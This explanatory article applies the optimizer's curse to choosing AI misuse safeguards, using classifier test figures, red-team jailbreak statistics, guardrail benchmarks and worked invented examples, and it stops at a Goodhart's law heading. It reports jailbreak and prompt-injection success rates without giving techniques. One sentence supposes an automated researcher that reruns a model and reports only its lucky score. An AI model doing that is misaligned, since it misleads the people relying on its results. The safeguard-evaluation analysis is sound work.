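# The optimizer's curse in choosing the most cost-effective AI safeguard

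## How the benefit and cost of an AI safeguard are estimated

The optimizer's curse is the tendency, when people choose between options using uncertain estimates, for the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. It affects AI safety when a developer or regulator compares several ways of reducing the harm an AI system might do and adopts the one estimated to achieve the most for its cost. The size of the effect depends on where the benefit and cost estimates come from and how far off they can be.

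A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards against misuse into three groups. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of safeguards that a developer might run together. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Separate models called classifiers read each prompt and reply and block the dangerous ones. Identity checks and account bans slow down repeat attempts. The developer also pays a bounty to outsiders who report jailbreaks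 (prompting tricks that get around the safeguards), then fixes the weaknesses they report.

### Measuring the benefit

A simple way to test a safeguard is to send the same set of harmful prompts to the model with and without it and count how many succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a test of classifiers that the company built for its Claude models. Of 10,000 jailbreaking prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

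Unlike prompts written in advance, human attackers can adapt when a safeguard blocks them, so developers also recruit red teams, people who try to break a safeguard under test conditions. Developers then compare the number of successful attacks with the effort spent. In Anthropic's first exercise, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

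*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's system by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The counts were small, which makes the comparison unreliable.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals in live traffic |
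|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the red team had found one more vulnerability in it, its rate would have been 0.010, slightly higher than the rates of the two versions above it.

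A block rate or vulnerability rate must still be converted into an estimate of harm, and Clymer and colleagues propose a way to do this. Each red-teamer's results form a curve that relates hours spent evading the safeguards to harmful requests fulfilled. The developer uses these curves to estimate how much the safeguards would slow an attacker in a model of misuse. If an attacker's requests would take ten days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds twenty, the attacker needs thirty days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after ten, and some attackers will give up before then. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a successful one, times the average chance of success over the lengths of time attackers are willing to invest. The safeguards' benefit is how much they reduce this expected harm. Most of the other inputs come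 from surveys of experts, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Incident data come from live use of the system and include blocked requests, banned accounts, and jailbreaks posted on forums or offered for sale. These data are valuable because they concern real attackers. But a log of blocked requests omits attempts that went undetected, so it cannot by itself give the share of attempts stopped. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover the full set, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

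When a harm is rare and catastrophic, there may be no incidents to count, so estimates have to rely on expert judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesize influenza, and 0.4% if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The forecast covers these measures jointly, so a company cannot use it to work out how much its own classifier reduces the risk.

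### Measuring the cost

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic's first published classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version adds roughly 1%, mainly because a check that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses much more. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5% of total running costs in some models. A classifier of a given size adds proportionally more to the cost of a small model than a large one, which may explain part of the difference.

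The cost of a safeguard, like its benefit, is estimated with error. One cost to users is wrongly refused requests. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure was an increase in refusals of about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. Compared with that rate, the improvement is about a third.

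Staff spend time reviewing flagged accounts, retraining classifiers and running red-team exercises. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for the one-week public demonstration, not including wages.

A safeguard's cost-effectiveness is its benefit divided by its cost, for instance the percentage points of harmful attempts stopped per million dollars of annual cost. To calculate it, a developer has to express the costs of computing, wages and refusals in the same currency. Putting a dollar value on a needless refusal, such as one that annoys a chemistry student, is a matter of judgement.

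### True value, estimate and sampling error

The true value of a safeguard is the benefit evaluators would find if they could study it with unlimited time and money. An estimate is the figure they get from an actual, limited evaluation. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, describes a language model evaluation as an experiment that gives a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity, and notes that researchers have mostly reported these results without error bars.

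An estimate is unbiased if it is correct on average over many repetitions of the evaluation, before anyone picks an option because of its score. A single unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value, and the standard error is the typical size of this random error.

For a pass rate the standard error takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard blocks 180 of 200 test prompts, or 90%. If the prompts are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share blocked and n the number of prompts:

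√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points.

An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 86% to 94%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. With 10,000 prompts, Anthropic's 4.4% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

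This is sampling error, the error from testing on a limited number of cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error formula suits the second, which is nearly always what someone buying a safeguard wants to know.

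The formula can also understate the error when prompts are related. Suppose the 200 prompts are 20 requests, each reworded ten times, and the safeguard treats all ten versions of a request alike. The test then has only 20 independent cases, and the standard error is 6.7 points, more than three times the figure for 200 independent prompts. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found gaps of that size on real benchmarks after accounting for related questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual bell-curve intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

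### Transfer error

Transfer error is the gap between a safeguard's performance on a test and its performance in use. If the test uses the wrong kind of prompt, adding more prompts of the same kind does not fix the problem.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much a safeguard's detection rate can vary between domains. It tested 19 guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and replies, on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. The researchers extracted rules from over 150 published policies and had language models write examples that broke each rule, along with similar-looking examples that did not. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 flagged 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples, but only 3.4% of the examples that broke rules drawn from the GDPR, the European data protection law. If the cybersecurity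 figure had come from just 1,000 prompts, its standard error would have been 1.4 points, which would have given a buyer no indication of the 72-point drop on the GDPR examples.

The ranking changes as well. A company that tested only on cybersecurity would have preferred LlamaGuard 4 to Nvidia's Aegis Permissive, which flagged 64.1% of those examples and 45.7% of the GDPR examples. Kang and colleagues also added attack text to examples that five of the strongest guardrails had all caught. IBM's Granite Guardian (5B) missed 93% of the altered examples on average, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, missed 20%.

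These differences are between tests with synthetic examples, so they are only analogous to transfer error in live use. The GDPR score, for example, matters little to a company whose users never handle personal data. A narrower comparison also found a large difference, however. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard 3 (8B) flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, but 54% of the attacks in a test where attackers plant instructions in the material that an AI agent reads while working with software tools. It blocked nearly the same share of harmless cases in both tests, 9% and 10%.

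Transfer error is hard to quantify because measuring it requires data from live use, which the test was meant to substitute for. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, only expert assessment supports the claim that the test requests represent real ones.

Official guidance covers parts of this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), agreed among bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to match test conditions to conditions of use and to choose a number of test items that balances statistical power against budget. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing. Under the AI Security Institute's principles for safeguards, a developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence with the help of third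 parties, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether all this is sufficient. Developers can use this procedure to judge whether a set of safeguards is good enough, but it doesn't show a team with a limited budget which safeguard to buy. GovAI finds no agreed way to judge how safeguards compare across models and deployments. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes no claim about the best combination of mitigations because measuring resistance to new attacks is still active research.

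### Five invented safeguards

In an invented example, a company can afford one of five safeguards, A to E, each of which costs $1 million a year. It has an unbiased estimate of the share of harmful attempts that each safeguard would stop.

| Safeguard (invented) | Estimated share of harmful attempts stopped | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 15 points |
| B | 44% | 5 points |
| C | 38% | 5 points |
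| D | 33% | 5 points |
| E | 25% | 10 points |

If sampling were the only source of error, A's standard error would come from a trial of about 11 attempts and B's from a trial of about 100. A might be a new method that the company has barely tried, and B one it has tested properly.

Because the safeguards cost the same, the one with the highest estimated benefit also has the highest estimated cost-effectiveness. A looks best, with 52 points per million dollars compared with 44 for B. The range within one standard error of the estimate is 37 to 67 for A and 39 to 49 for B. This ranking does not settle whether the company should buy A, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

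## Why the best-looking option is overestimated

Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low. A safeguard is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. A company that always buys the safeguard with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its choice more often than it underestimates it, even if its testers treat every safeguard alike.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it occurs under weak assumptions. They wrote for decision analysts, who help organisations choose by estimating the value of each option and recommending the one with the highest estimate.

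### The theorem and its proof

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof and reproduces several of Smith and Winkler's examples. Here, μ is an option's true value and V is its estimate. In Smith and Winkler's setting, V might come from a $50,000 consulting study when working out μ would cost millions.

The theorem assumes that the estimates are conditionally unbiased, which means unbiased whatever the true values happen to be:

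E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every option i.

The decision maker picks the option with the highest V. According to the theorem, the expected disappointment (the average of V − μ for the chosen option) is never negative.

To prove it, compare the chosen option with the truly best one, meaning the option with the highest μ. They may be the same option, but the decision maker cannot tell. In every case,

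V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

1. The left-hand inequality holds because the best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's, so subtracting it leaves no more.
2. The right-hand inequality holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, so replacing its estimate with the best option's cannot increase the result.
3. Over many repetitions of the evaluation, V(best) − μ(best) averages zero, because the best option's estimate is unbiased. The expression on the far left is never smaller than this, so its average is at least zero.

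Suppose that, of the invented safeguards A to E, A has an estimate of 52% but would actually stop 37% of harmful attempts, and the best is B, with an estimate of 44% and a true value of 41%. The three expressions are then 52 − 37 = 15 points, 52 − 41 = 11 points and 44 − 41 = 3 points. If the company reran its trials many times, B's errors would cancel out, so the third expression would average zero. A's errors would also cancel out over all the trials, but the company buys A only after trials in which A scores highest, and in those trials A's errors are mostly upward. When A's score is too low, the company buys another safeguard and never finds out that it underestimated A.

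*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's result, points out that the expected disappointment is zero only if the best option is certain to be chosen. If there is any chance that error will put the wrong option on top, the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated.

### What the theorem assumes

The two inequalities hold for any set of numbers. Only the averaging step needs a statistical assumption, which is that the estimate for the best option is unbiased. The errors do not have to be normally distributed, independent or equally large, and the evaluators can test each option in a different way. A company that compares one safeguard's red-team results with an expert forecast for another is just as exposed to the curse as one that runs the same benchmark on both.

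The theorem isolates the error caused by selection by assuming that each estimate is unbiased before selection, but safeguard tests can be biased. If a red team were much more skilled than real attackers, every safeguard might look ten points worse in the test than in use. This downward bias might outweigh the effect of selection, so the winner could do better than its estimate. If the test prompts were easier to catch than real attacks, the winner would fall short of its estimate by more than selection alone would cause.

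The theorem assumes that estimates are conditionally unbiased. An estimate deliberately pulled towards the average of similar options does not meet this condition, because it is too low for truly excellent options and too high for poor ones. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction adjusts estimates in this way, so the theorem does not apply to the corrected estimates.

### Earlier and parallel discoveries

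Writers on corporate finance had noticed the pattern three decades earlier. K. C. Brown published *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* in the Journal of Finance in 1974. According to Rasmusen (1992), Brown and later Smidt observed that the measured values of adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms do not adopt projects with low measured values. Miller later suggested that managers make a conservative adjustment when budgeting for investment.

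Smith and Winkler use the term "postdecision surprise" as Harrison and March did in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Administrative Science Quarterly, 1984). It means the actual value of a choice minus the decision maker's estimate, so a negative surprise is a disappointment.

Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) reached the same result independently in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, which they submitted in October 2003. Their example is a country that wants to use the better of two methods of teaching mathematics in each school district. A study estimates both methods' test scores in every district, and officials pick the method with the higher estimate. If the officials then average the winning estimates to predict the national score, the prediction will be too high. Rogard and colleagues explain that this happens because the maximum is a convex function, and applying a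 convex function to unbiased estimates generally gives a result that is biased upward.

In *The optimizer's curse*, a post on his statistics blog, Gelman (2026) compares the two papers. Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options, while he and his co-authors consider many choices, each between two options. He thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better and makes a much stronger case that the problem is important.

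### How the effect grows with the number of options

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how many options there are, how precise the estimates are, and how far apart the true values lie. In the simplest case, all options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for up to ten such options. The right-hand column below follows from the fact that the highest estimate can be too low only if every estimate is too low, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ for n options.

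| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment, in standard errors | Chance that the winner's estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% |

The figure for two options is easy to check with a decomposition that Rogard and colleagues use. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two unbiased estimates is unbiased, so the overestimate comes entirely from half the distance. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. A normal quantity centred on zero is on average 0.80 standard deviations from zero, so the average overestimate is half of 0.80 × 1.41, or 0.56.

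Each further option adds less to the expected disappointment, which is about 1.5 standard errors with 10 options, 2.0 with 30 and 2.5 with 100. For most teams, the size of the standard error matters more than the number of options. If a team compares four equally good safeguards, the winner's estimate will be about 5 points too high on average when each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, and about 15 points too high when the standard error is 15 points.

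### How the effect falls as true values separate

The chosen option is overestimated most when all the options have the same true value. Its error can't exceed the largest error among the options, and when the true values are equal, the chosen option always has that largest error. When the true values differ, an option with a smaller error can win because it really is better.

Smith and Winkler measured the decline by simulating three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with a standard error of 1 for each estimate. A separation of 1.0 therefore means that the best option is one standard error better than the middle one, which is one standard error better than the worst. Their 2006 paper printed the wrong figures for expected disappointment, and Ben-Haim's notes copy them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, their original article, blamed an error in the simulation model,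 which a consultant named Tim Nieman had helped them to discover. These are some of the corrected figures:

| Separation, in standard errors | Expected disappointment, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The effect declines slowly at first as separation increases. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker chooses correctly almost three times out of four, but the expected disappointment is nearly two thirds of its maximum. This is partly because correct choices also come with inflated estimates, since the best option is more likely to win when its error is upward. Someone who is fairly confident of having picked the right safeguard therefore has less reason to be confident in its score than in the choice itself.

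Suppose three safeguards truly stop 35%, 40% and 45% of harmful attempts, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest estimate will be 2.7 points too high on average. If the true values were 30%, 40% and 50%, it would be too high by about 1 point.

A buyer cannot tell how far apart the safeguards' true values are just from the gaps between their estimates, because error also spreads the estimates out. If three safeguards had identical true values and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the highest and lowest estimates would typically differ by 8 or 9 points.

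### Why shared errors reduce the effect

All these figures are for independent errors, but in practice estimates often have errors in common. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

They illustrate the consequences with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Suppose that two safeguards both actually stop 40% of attempts and that each estimate is either 35% or 45%. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 45%, so the higher estimate averages 42.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are 45% half the time and 35% the other half, so the higher estimate averages 40%, which is correct.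 If the errors always go in opposite directions, the higher estimate is always 45%, which is 5 points too high.

An error that all the options share moves every estimate by the same amount, so it cannot change which option ranks first. Only the part of the error that is specific to each option creates the curse. If the options have equal true values and equally precise estimates, and the errors are normal with the same correlation ρ between every pair (from 0 for no relationship to 1 for errors that always coincide), the expected disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For ten options, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 1.54 standard errors to 1.09, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 0.77.

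AI developers often create such a correlation unintentionally by running every candidate on the same test cases. If many of those cases happen to be clumsy attacks, every filter's score goes up. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that when several models are scored on one shared test set, the winner's score is too high on average. Their proof doesn't assume that the models are independent. Sharing a test set therefore reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it, unless the candidates succeed and fail on exactly the same cases.

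Correlation between errors also doesn't make the individual scores more accurate. A company that tests ten filters on one easy set of prompts may rank them well and still overestimate all of them, including the winner. Over many randomly drawn sets, the easy and hard ones balance out, so the shared error doesn't affect the expected disappointment. But the company has drawn only one set, and its estimate of the winner's performance includes that set's error.

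### Ten equally good filters

Suppose, in another invented example, that a company tests ten filters, each of which truly blocks 90% of harmful prompts. It tests each one on its own 200 independent prompts, so every score has a standard error of 2.12 percentage points. The expected disappointment for ten equal options is 1.54 standard errors:

1.54 × 2.12 = 3.3 points.

The winner therefore scores about 93% on average. (The exact figure is slightly below 93.3%, because scores near 100% have less room to rise than to fall.) A single filter of this quality would have about a 9% chance of scoring 93% or more, but the chance that at least one of ten does is over 60%.

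An error of three points is small relative to a score of 93%, but large relative to the share of harmful prompts that get through, which is the company's main concern. The company will expect 7% of harmful prompts to get past the filter when the true figure is 10%. If users send 10,000 harmful prompts in a year, it will plan for about 700 failures and get about 1,000, which is over 40% more.

More testing reduces the excess, but slowly, because the excess is proportional to the standard error, which falls with the square root of the number of prompts. With 800 prompts per filter, the winner would score about 91.6%. Bringing the average excess down to half a point would take about 8,500 prompts per filter. De la Pena and colleagues show the same pattern for errors of almost any shape, if the test is long enough. When the winner's unearned lead is counted in extra successes, half of it arises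 in the first quarter of the test.

Making many such choices does not remove the overestimate either, as the school districts in Rogard and colleagues' example suggest. Suppose the company picks the better of two filters for each of 20 categories of harm, again with a true block rate of 90% for every filter and 200 prompts per test. Each winner's score is too high by 0.56 standard errors, or 1.2 points, on average, so the mean of the 20 winning scores is also 1.2 points too high on average. Random errors partly cancel out in this mean, so its standard error is only about 0.4 points. The company could end up with a figure for its whole system that looks precise but is too high by three times its standard error.

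### Disappointment and regret

In the ten-filter example, the company's choice is sound because all the filters are equally good. Its only mistake is expecting too much from the one it bought. Gelman similarly points out in his post that the curse affects the estimate of a decision's value, while the decision itself may still be sensible.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines three quantities that separate these issues. The paper is about A/B testing, in which a business tries different versions of something on randomly chosen groups of people and adopts the one that performs best, but the definitions apply equally well to safeguards. The right-hand column uses the earlier invented case, in which the company buys A, with an estimate of 52% and a true value of 37%, although B's true value is 41%.

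| Quantity | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of the chosen option | Chosen option's estimate minus its own true value | 52 − 37 = 15 points |
| Overestimate relative to the best option | Chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value | 52 − 41 = 11 points |
| Regret | Best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value | 41 − 37 = 4 points |

Berman and colleagues call the 15-point error the selective winner's curse and the 11-point error the global winner's curse. The average overestimate of the chosen option is called the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the overestimate of the chosen option, which would make the regret here 15 points instead of 4.

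The overestimate of the chosen option minus the overestimate relative to the best option always equals the regret. The proof takes one line, because the estimate appears in both and cancels out:

[V(chosen) − μ(chosen)] − [V(chosen) − μ(best)] = μ(best) − μ(chosen).

With the invented figures, the company's 15-point disappointment has two parts. A's estimate is 11 points higher than what the best safeguard could have delivered, and the other 4 points are the loss from buying A instead of B.

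Regret is never negative, since no option can be truly better than the best one. The overestimate of the chosen option and the overestimate relative to the best can be negative in a single decision, when the chosen option's estimate happens to be too low, but neither is negative on average. This follows from the inequalities in the proof of the theorem, whose first two expressions are these overestimates.

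The distinction also seems to explain the mistake in Smith and Winkler's original paper. At a separation of 1.0, the paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22 standard errors, but the correct value is 0.54. Recalculating the example shows that 0.22 is the average overestimate relative to the best option's true value. The incorrect figures at other separations fit the same explanation, so the simulation probably subtracted the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's. The difference between 0.54 and 0.22 is then the average regret, 0.32. At a separation of 2.0, the decision maker picks the wrong option about 8% of the time, nearly always the middle one, and loses 2 standard errors. The average regret is therefore about 0.16, which matches the gap between the correct figure of 0.21 and the incorrect one of 0.05.

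A general limit exists for the average overestimate relative to the best option. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives it for M options as

√((M − 1)/M × the sum of the squared standard errors).

The limit holds even if the errors are not normal. For safeguards A to E, the squared standard errors are 225, 25, 25, 25 and 100. They add up to 400, more than half of it from A, so the limit is √(4/5 × 400), or about 18 points. The limit can be well above the expected overestimate when errors are independent and normal. For ten equally good options estimated with the same precision, the limit is 3 standard errors, but the expected overestimate with such errors is 1.54.

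Which quantity matters depends on the company's purpose. If it has to state the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place, it needs to know how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. If it only wants the most effective safeguard, the relevant quantity is regret, which depends only on which option it chooses. Berman and colleagues found that methods that reduce one of these quantities well can do badly on another. In the invented case, subtracting 15 points from every estimate would bring A's figure down to its true value of 37%, but A would still rank first and the company would still lose four points by buying it.

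## Winner's curse, regression to the mean, optimism bias and Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is only one of several reasons a safeguard can do worse in use than in its test. Suppose safeguard A scored 52% in its trial but stops 37% of harmful attempts in use. If the company picked A because it had the highest of five scores, the optimizer's curse could explain the 15-point fall. But the winner's curse in an auction, regression to the mean, optimism bias, publication bias or Goodhart's law could produce the same fall, and each would need a different remedy.

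### The winner's curse in auctions

In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. The engineers noted that oil companies had earned less from leases in the Gulf of Mexico than they had intended. They argued that this happened because the highest bidder for a lease tends to be the company that has most overestimated the oil in it.

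*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes how the curse arises in a common value auction, where the object is worth the same to every bidder but none of them knows how much. Each bidder gets an unbiased estimate from its experts, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win. The winner may then lose money by paying more than the object is worth, or make a profit but find that the object is worth less than its experts estimated. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modelled the engineers' hypothesis and found that it holds much more generally than they had proposed.

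An auction produces several estimates of one object's value, whereas a company choosing a safeguard has one estimate for each of several safeguards. If the safeguards all have the same true value, the second kind of disappointment has the same mathematics as the optimizer's curse, and the highest estimate is too high by the same amount in both cases.

The winner's curse can outweigh a bias in the other direction. Thaler describes 48 auctions that Bazerman and Samuelson held among business students, who bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction. In theory, the larger groups should have made $4.68 per auction, but they bid more aggressively against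 more rivals when they should have been more cautious.

Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases found that firms lost an average of about $192,000 per lease. Another, which used different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates, found that the firms made profits, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

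In *Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin use the term only for a bidder's systematic failure to allow for what winning implies about its own estimate. A bidder that makes the right allowance avoids the winner's curse in this sense, although its original estimate is still too high on average when it wins. Kagel and Levin criticise economists who use the term for the overestimate itself.

Statisticians now often call the optimizer's curse the "winner's curse", even when there is no auction. Berman and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the term to online experiments at Meta that use the same data to select a treatment and estimate its effect. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, defines the winner's curse as the tendency for estimated effects to be too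 high when they are selected for being large, and cites work in genetics.

The winner's curse could arise if four companies bid for exclusive rights to Safeguard A. Suppose the safeguard would stop 37% of harmful attempts for any of them, and each company estimates that figure from its own trial, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. The highest of the four estimates will average about 52%. Each bidder sees only its own estimate, whereas a company comparing five safeguards sees all five. A bidder can correct for the curse by lowering its estimate before bidding, and by lowering it further when there are more rivals.

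### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of things that are extreme on one measurement to be closer to average on another. It occurs whenever the two measurements are imperfectly correlated. If they have the same average and spread and a linear relationship with correlation ρ, then

expected second score = average + ρ × (first score − average).

If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.6, safeguards that score 10 points above average on the first test will average 6 points above it on the second. Those that score 10 points below average will average 6 points below it, so the worst performers seem to improve. Safeguards that do best on the second test will likewise tend to have scored closer to average on the first.

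Regression to the mean happens even when no one chooses an option. If a company tests 50 safeguards twice and buys none of them, the top scores from the first test will still tend to fall in the second, and the bottom ones will tend to rise. The optimizer's curse concerns only the chosen option, and compares its estimate with its true value instead of a second score. It also doesn't require the options to belong to a group with a meaningful average. When a company picks the top scorer from a group of similar safeguards and tests it again, both terms describe the fall in its score.

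A company that has only one safeguard can still see regression to the mean. Suppose it tests A every month, and the results average 37% over the year but reach 52% in March. April's result will probably be close to 37%, even if neither the safeguard nor the attackers have changed. The company can correct for this by averaging several months' results.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that evaluators without an equivalent comparison group can easily mistake regression to the mean for the result of a programme. An AI company could make the same mistake if it added a filter to whichever product had the most incidents last month and credited the filter with any later fall. Incidents in that product would probably fall even if the filter did nothing. To measure the filter's effect, the company could pick several products with many incidents, add the filter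 to a random half, and compare the two halves.

### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is a tendency to overestimate benefits or underestimate costs, and it is present in each estimate before anyone makes a choice. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues found that transport projects on average cost more and delivered smaller benefits than forecast. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) describes Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would have been scattered more evenly around zero, so the people promoting the projects must have misrepresented them.

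Eliasson and Fosgerau reject this inference because researchers see outcomes only for projects that went ahead. If planners favour projects with good forecasts, the ones they build will do worse than forecast on average, even when the forecasts for all the proposals were unbiased. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that promoters deceive people, but argue that an average overrun cannot by itself show it.

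They assume only that forecast errors average zero over all proposals, which is not quite enough for their formal result. The result does hold if forecasts are conditionally unbiased, as the theorem on the optimizer's curse assumes.

Eliasson and Fosgerau illustrated the effect with 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. The selected projects had cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, which grew when more projects competed. But they were still far better than projects picked at random, so the noisy ratio was useful for choosing what to build.

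Some governments correct for optimism by adding a standard percentage, called an uplift, to estimated costs. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that an equal uplift for every project makes the budget more realistic but doesn't change which projects rank highest. An uplift improves the choice of projects only if planners know that some classes of project have a larger bias than others. Requiring a higher estimated return for approval increases the average overestimate among approved projects, because only those with better forecasts are approved.

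In the safeguard example, suppose the testers used attacks that were easier to stop than real ones, which made all five scores 15 points too high. A would achieve 37% in use instead of 52%, and B would have achieved 29% instead of 44% if the company had bought it. The company could correct for this by comparing past test scores with results in use and subtracting the average shortfall from each new score. If only A's score were inflated, this correction would make the company underestimate the other four.

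### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when a result is more likely to become public because of what it shows. It affects what readers see, so it can mislead a buyer who hasn't compared any options, unlike the optimizer's curse, which affects what a decision maker does.

Suppose A's vendor runs four independent trials, each with a standard error of 15 points, and publishes only the best. If A's true value is 37%, the published figure will average about 52%, even if every trial is conducted perfectly and reported accurately. It is too high for the same reason as the highest bidder's estimate in the auction. The remedy is to obtain all four results and average them, which gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 7.5 points. An automated researcher that reran a model until it got a lucky score, and reported only that score, would create the same problem.

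The two kinds of selection can also occur together. *MUSE* describes work by Lee and Shen (2018) on companies that run many online experiments. Adding up the estimated effects from only the statistically significant experiments overstates their total impact. If a company also launches only the features tested in those experiments, it has used the same results to decide which features to launch and which effects to count.

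### Goodhart's law

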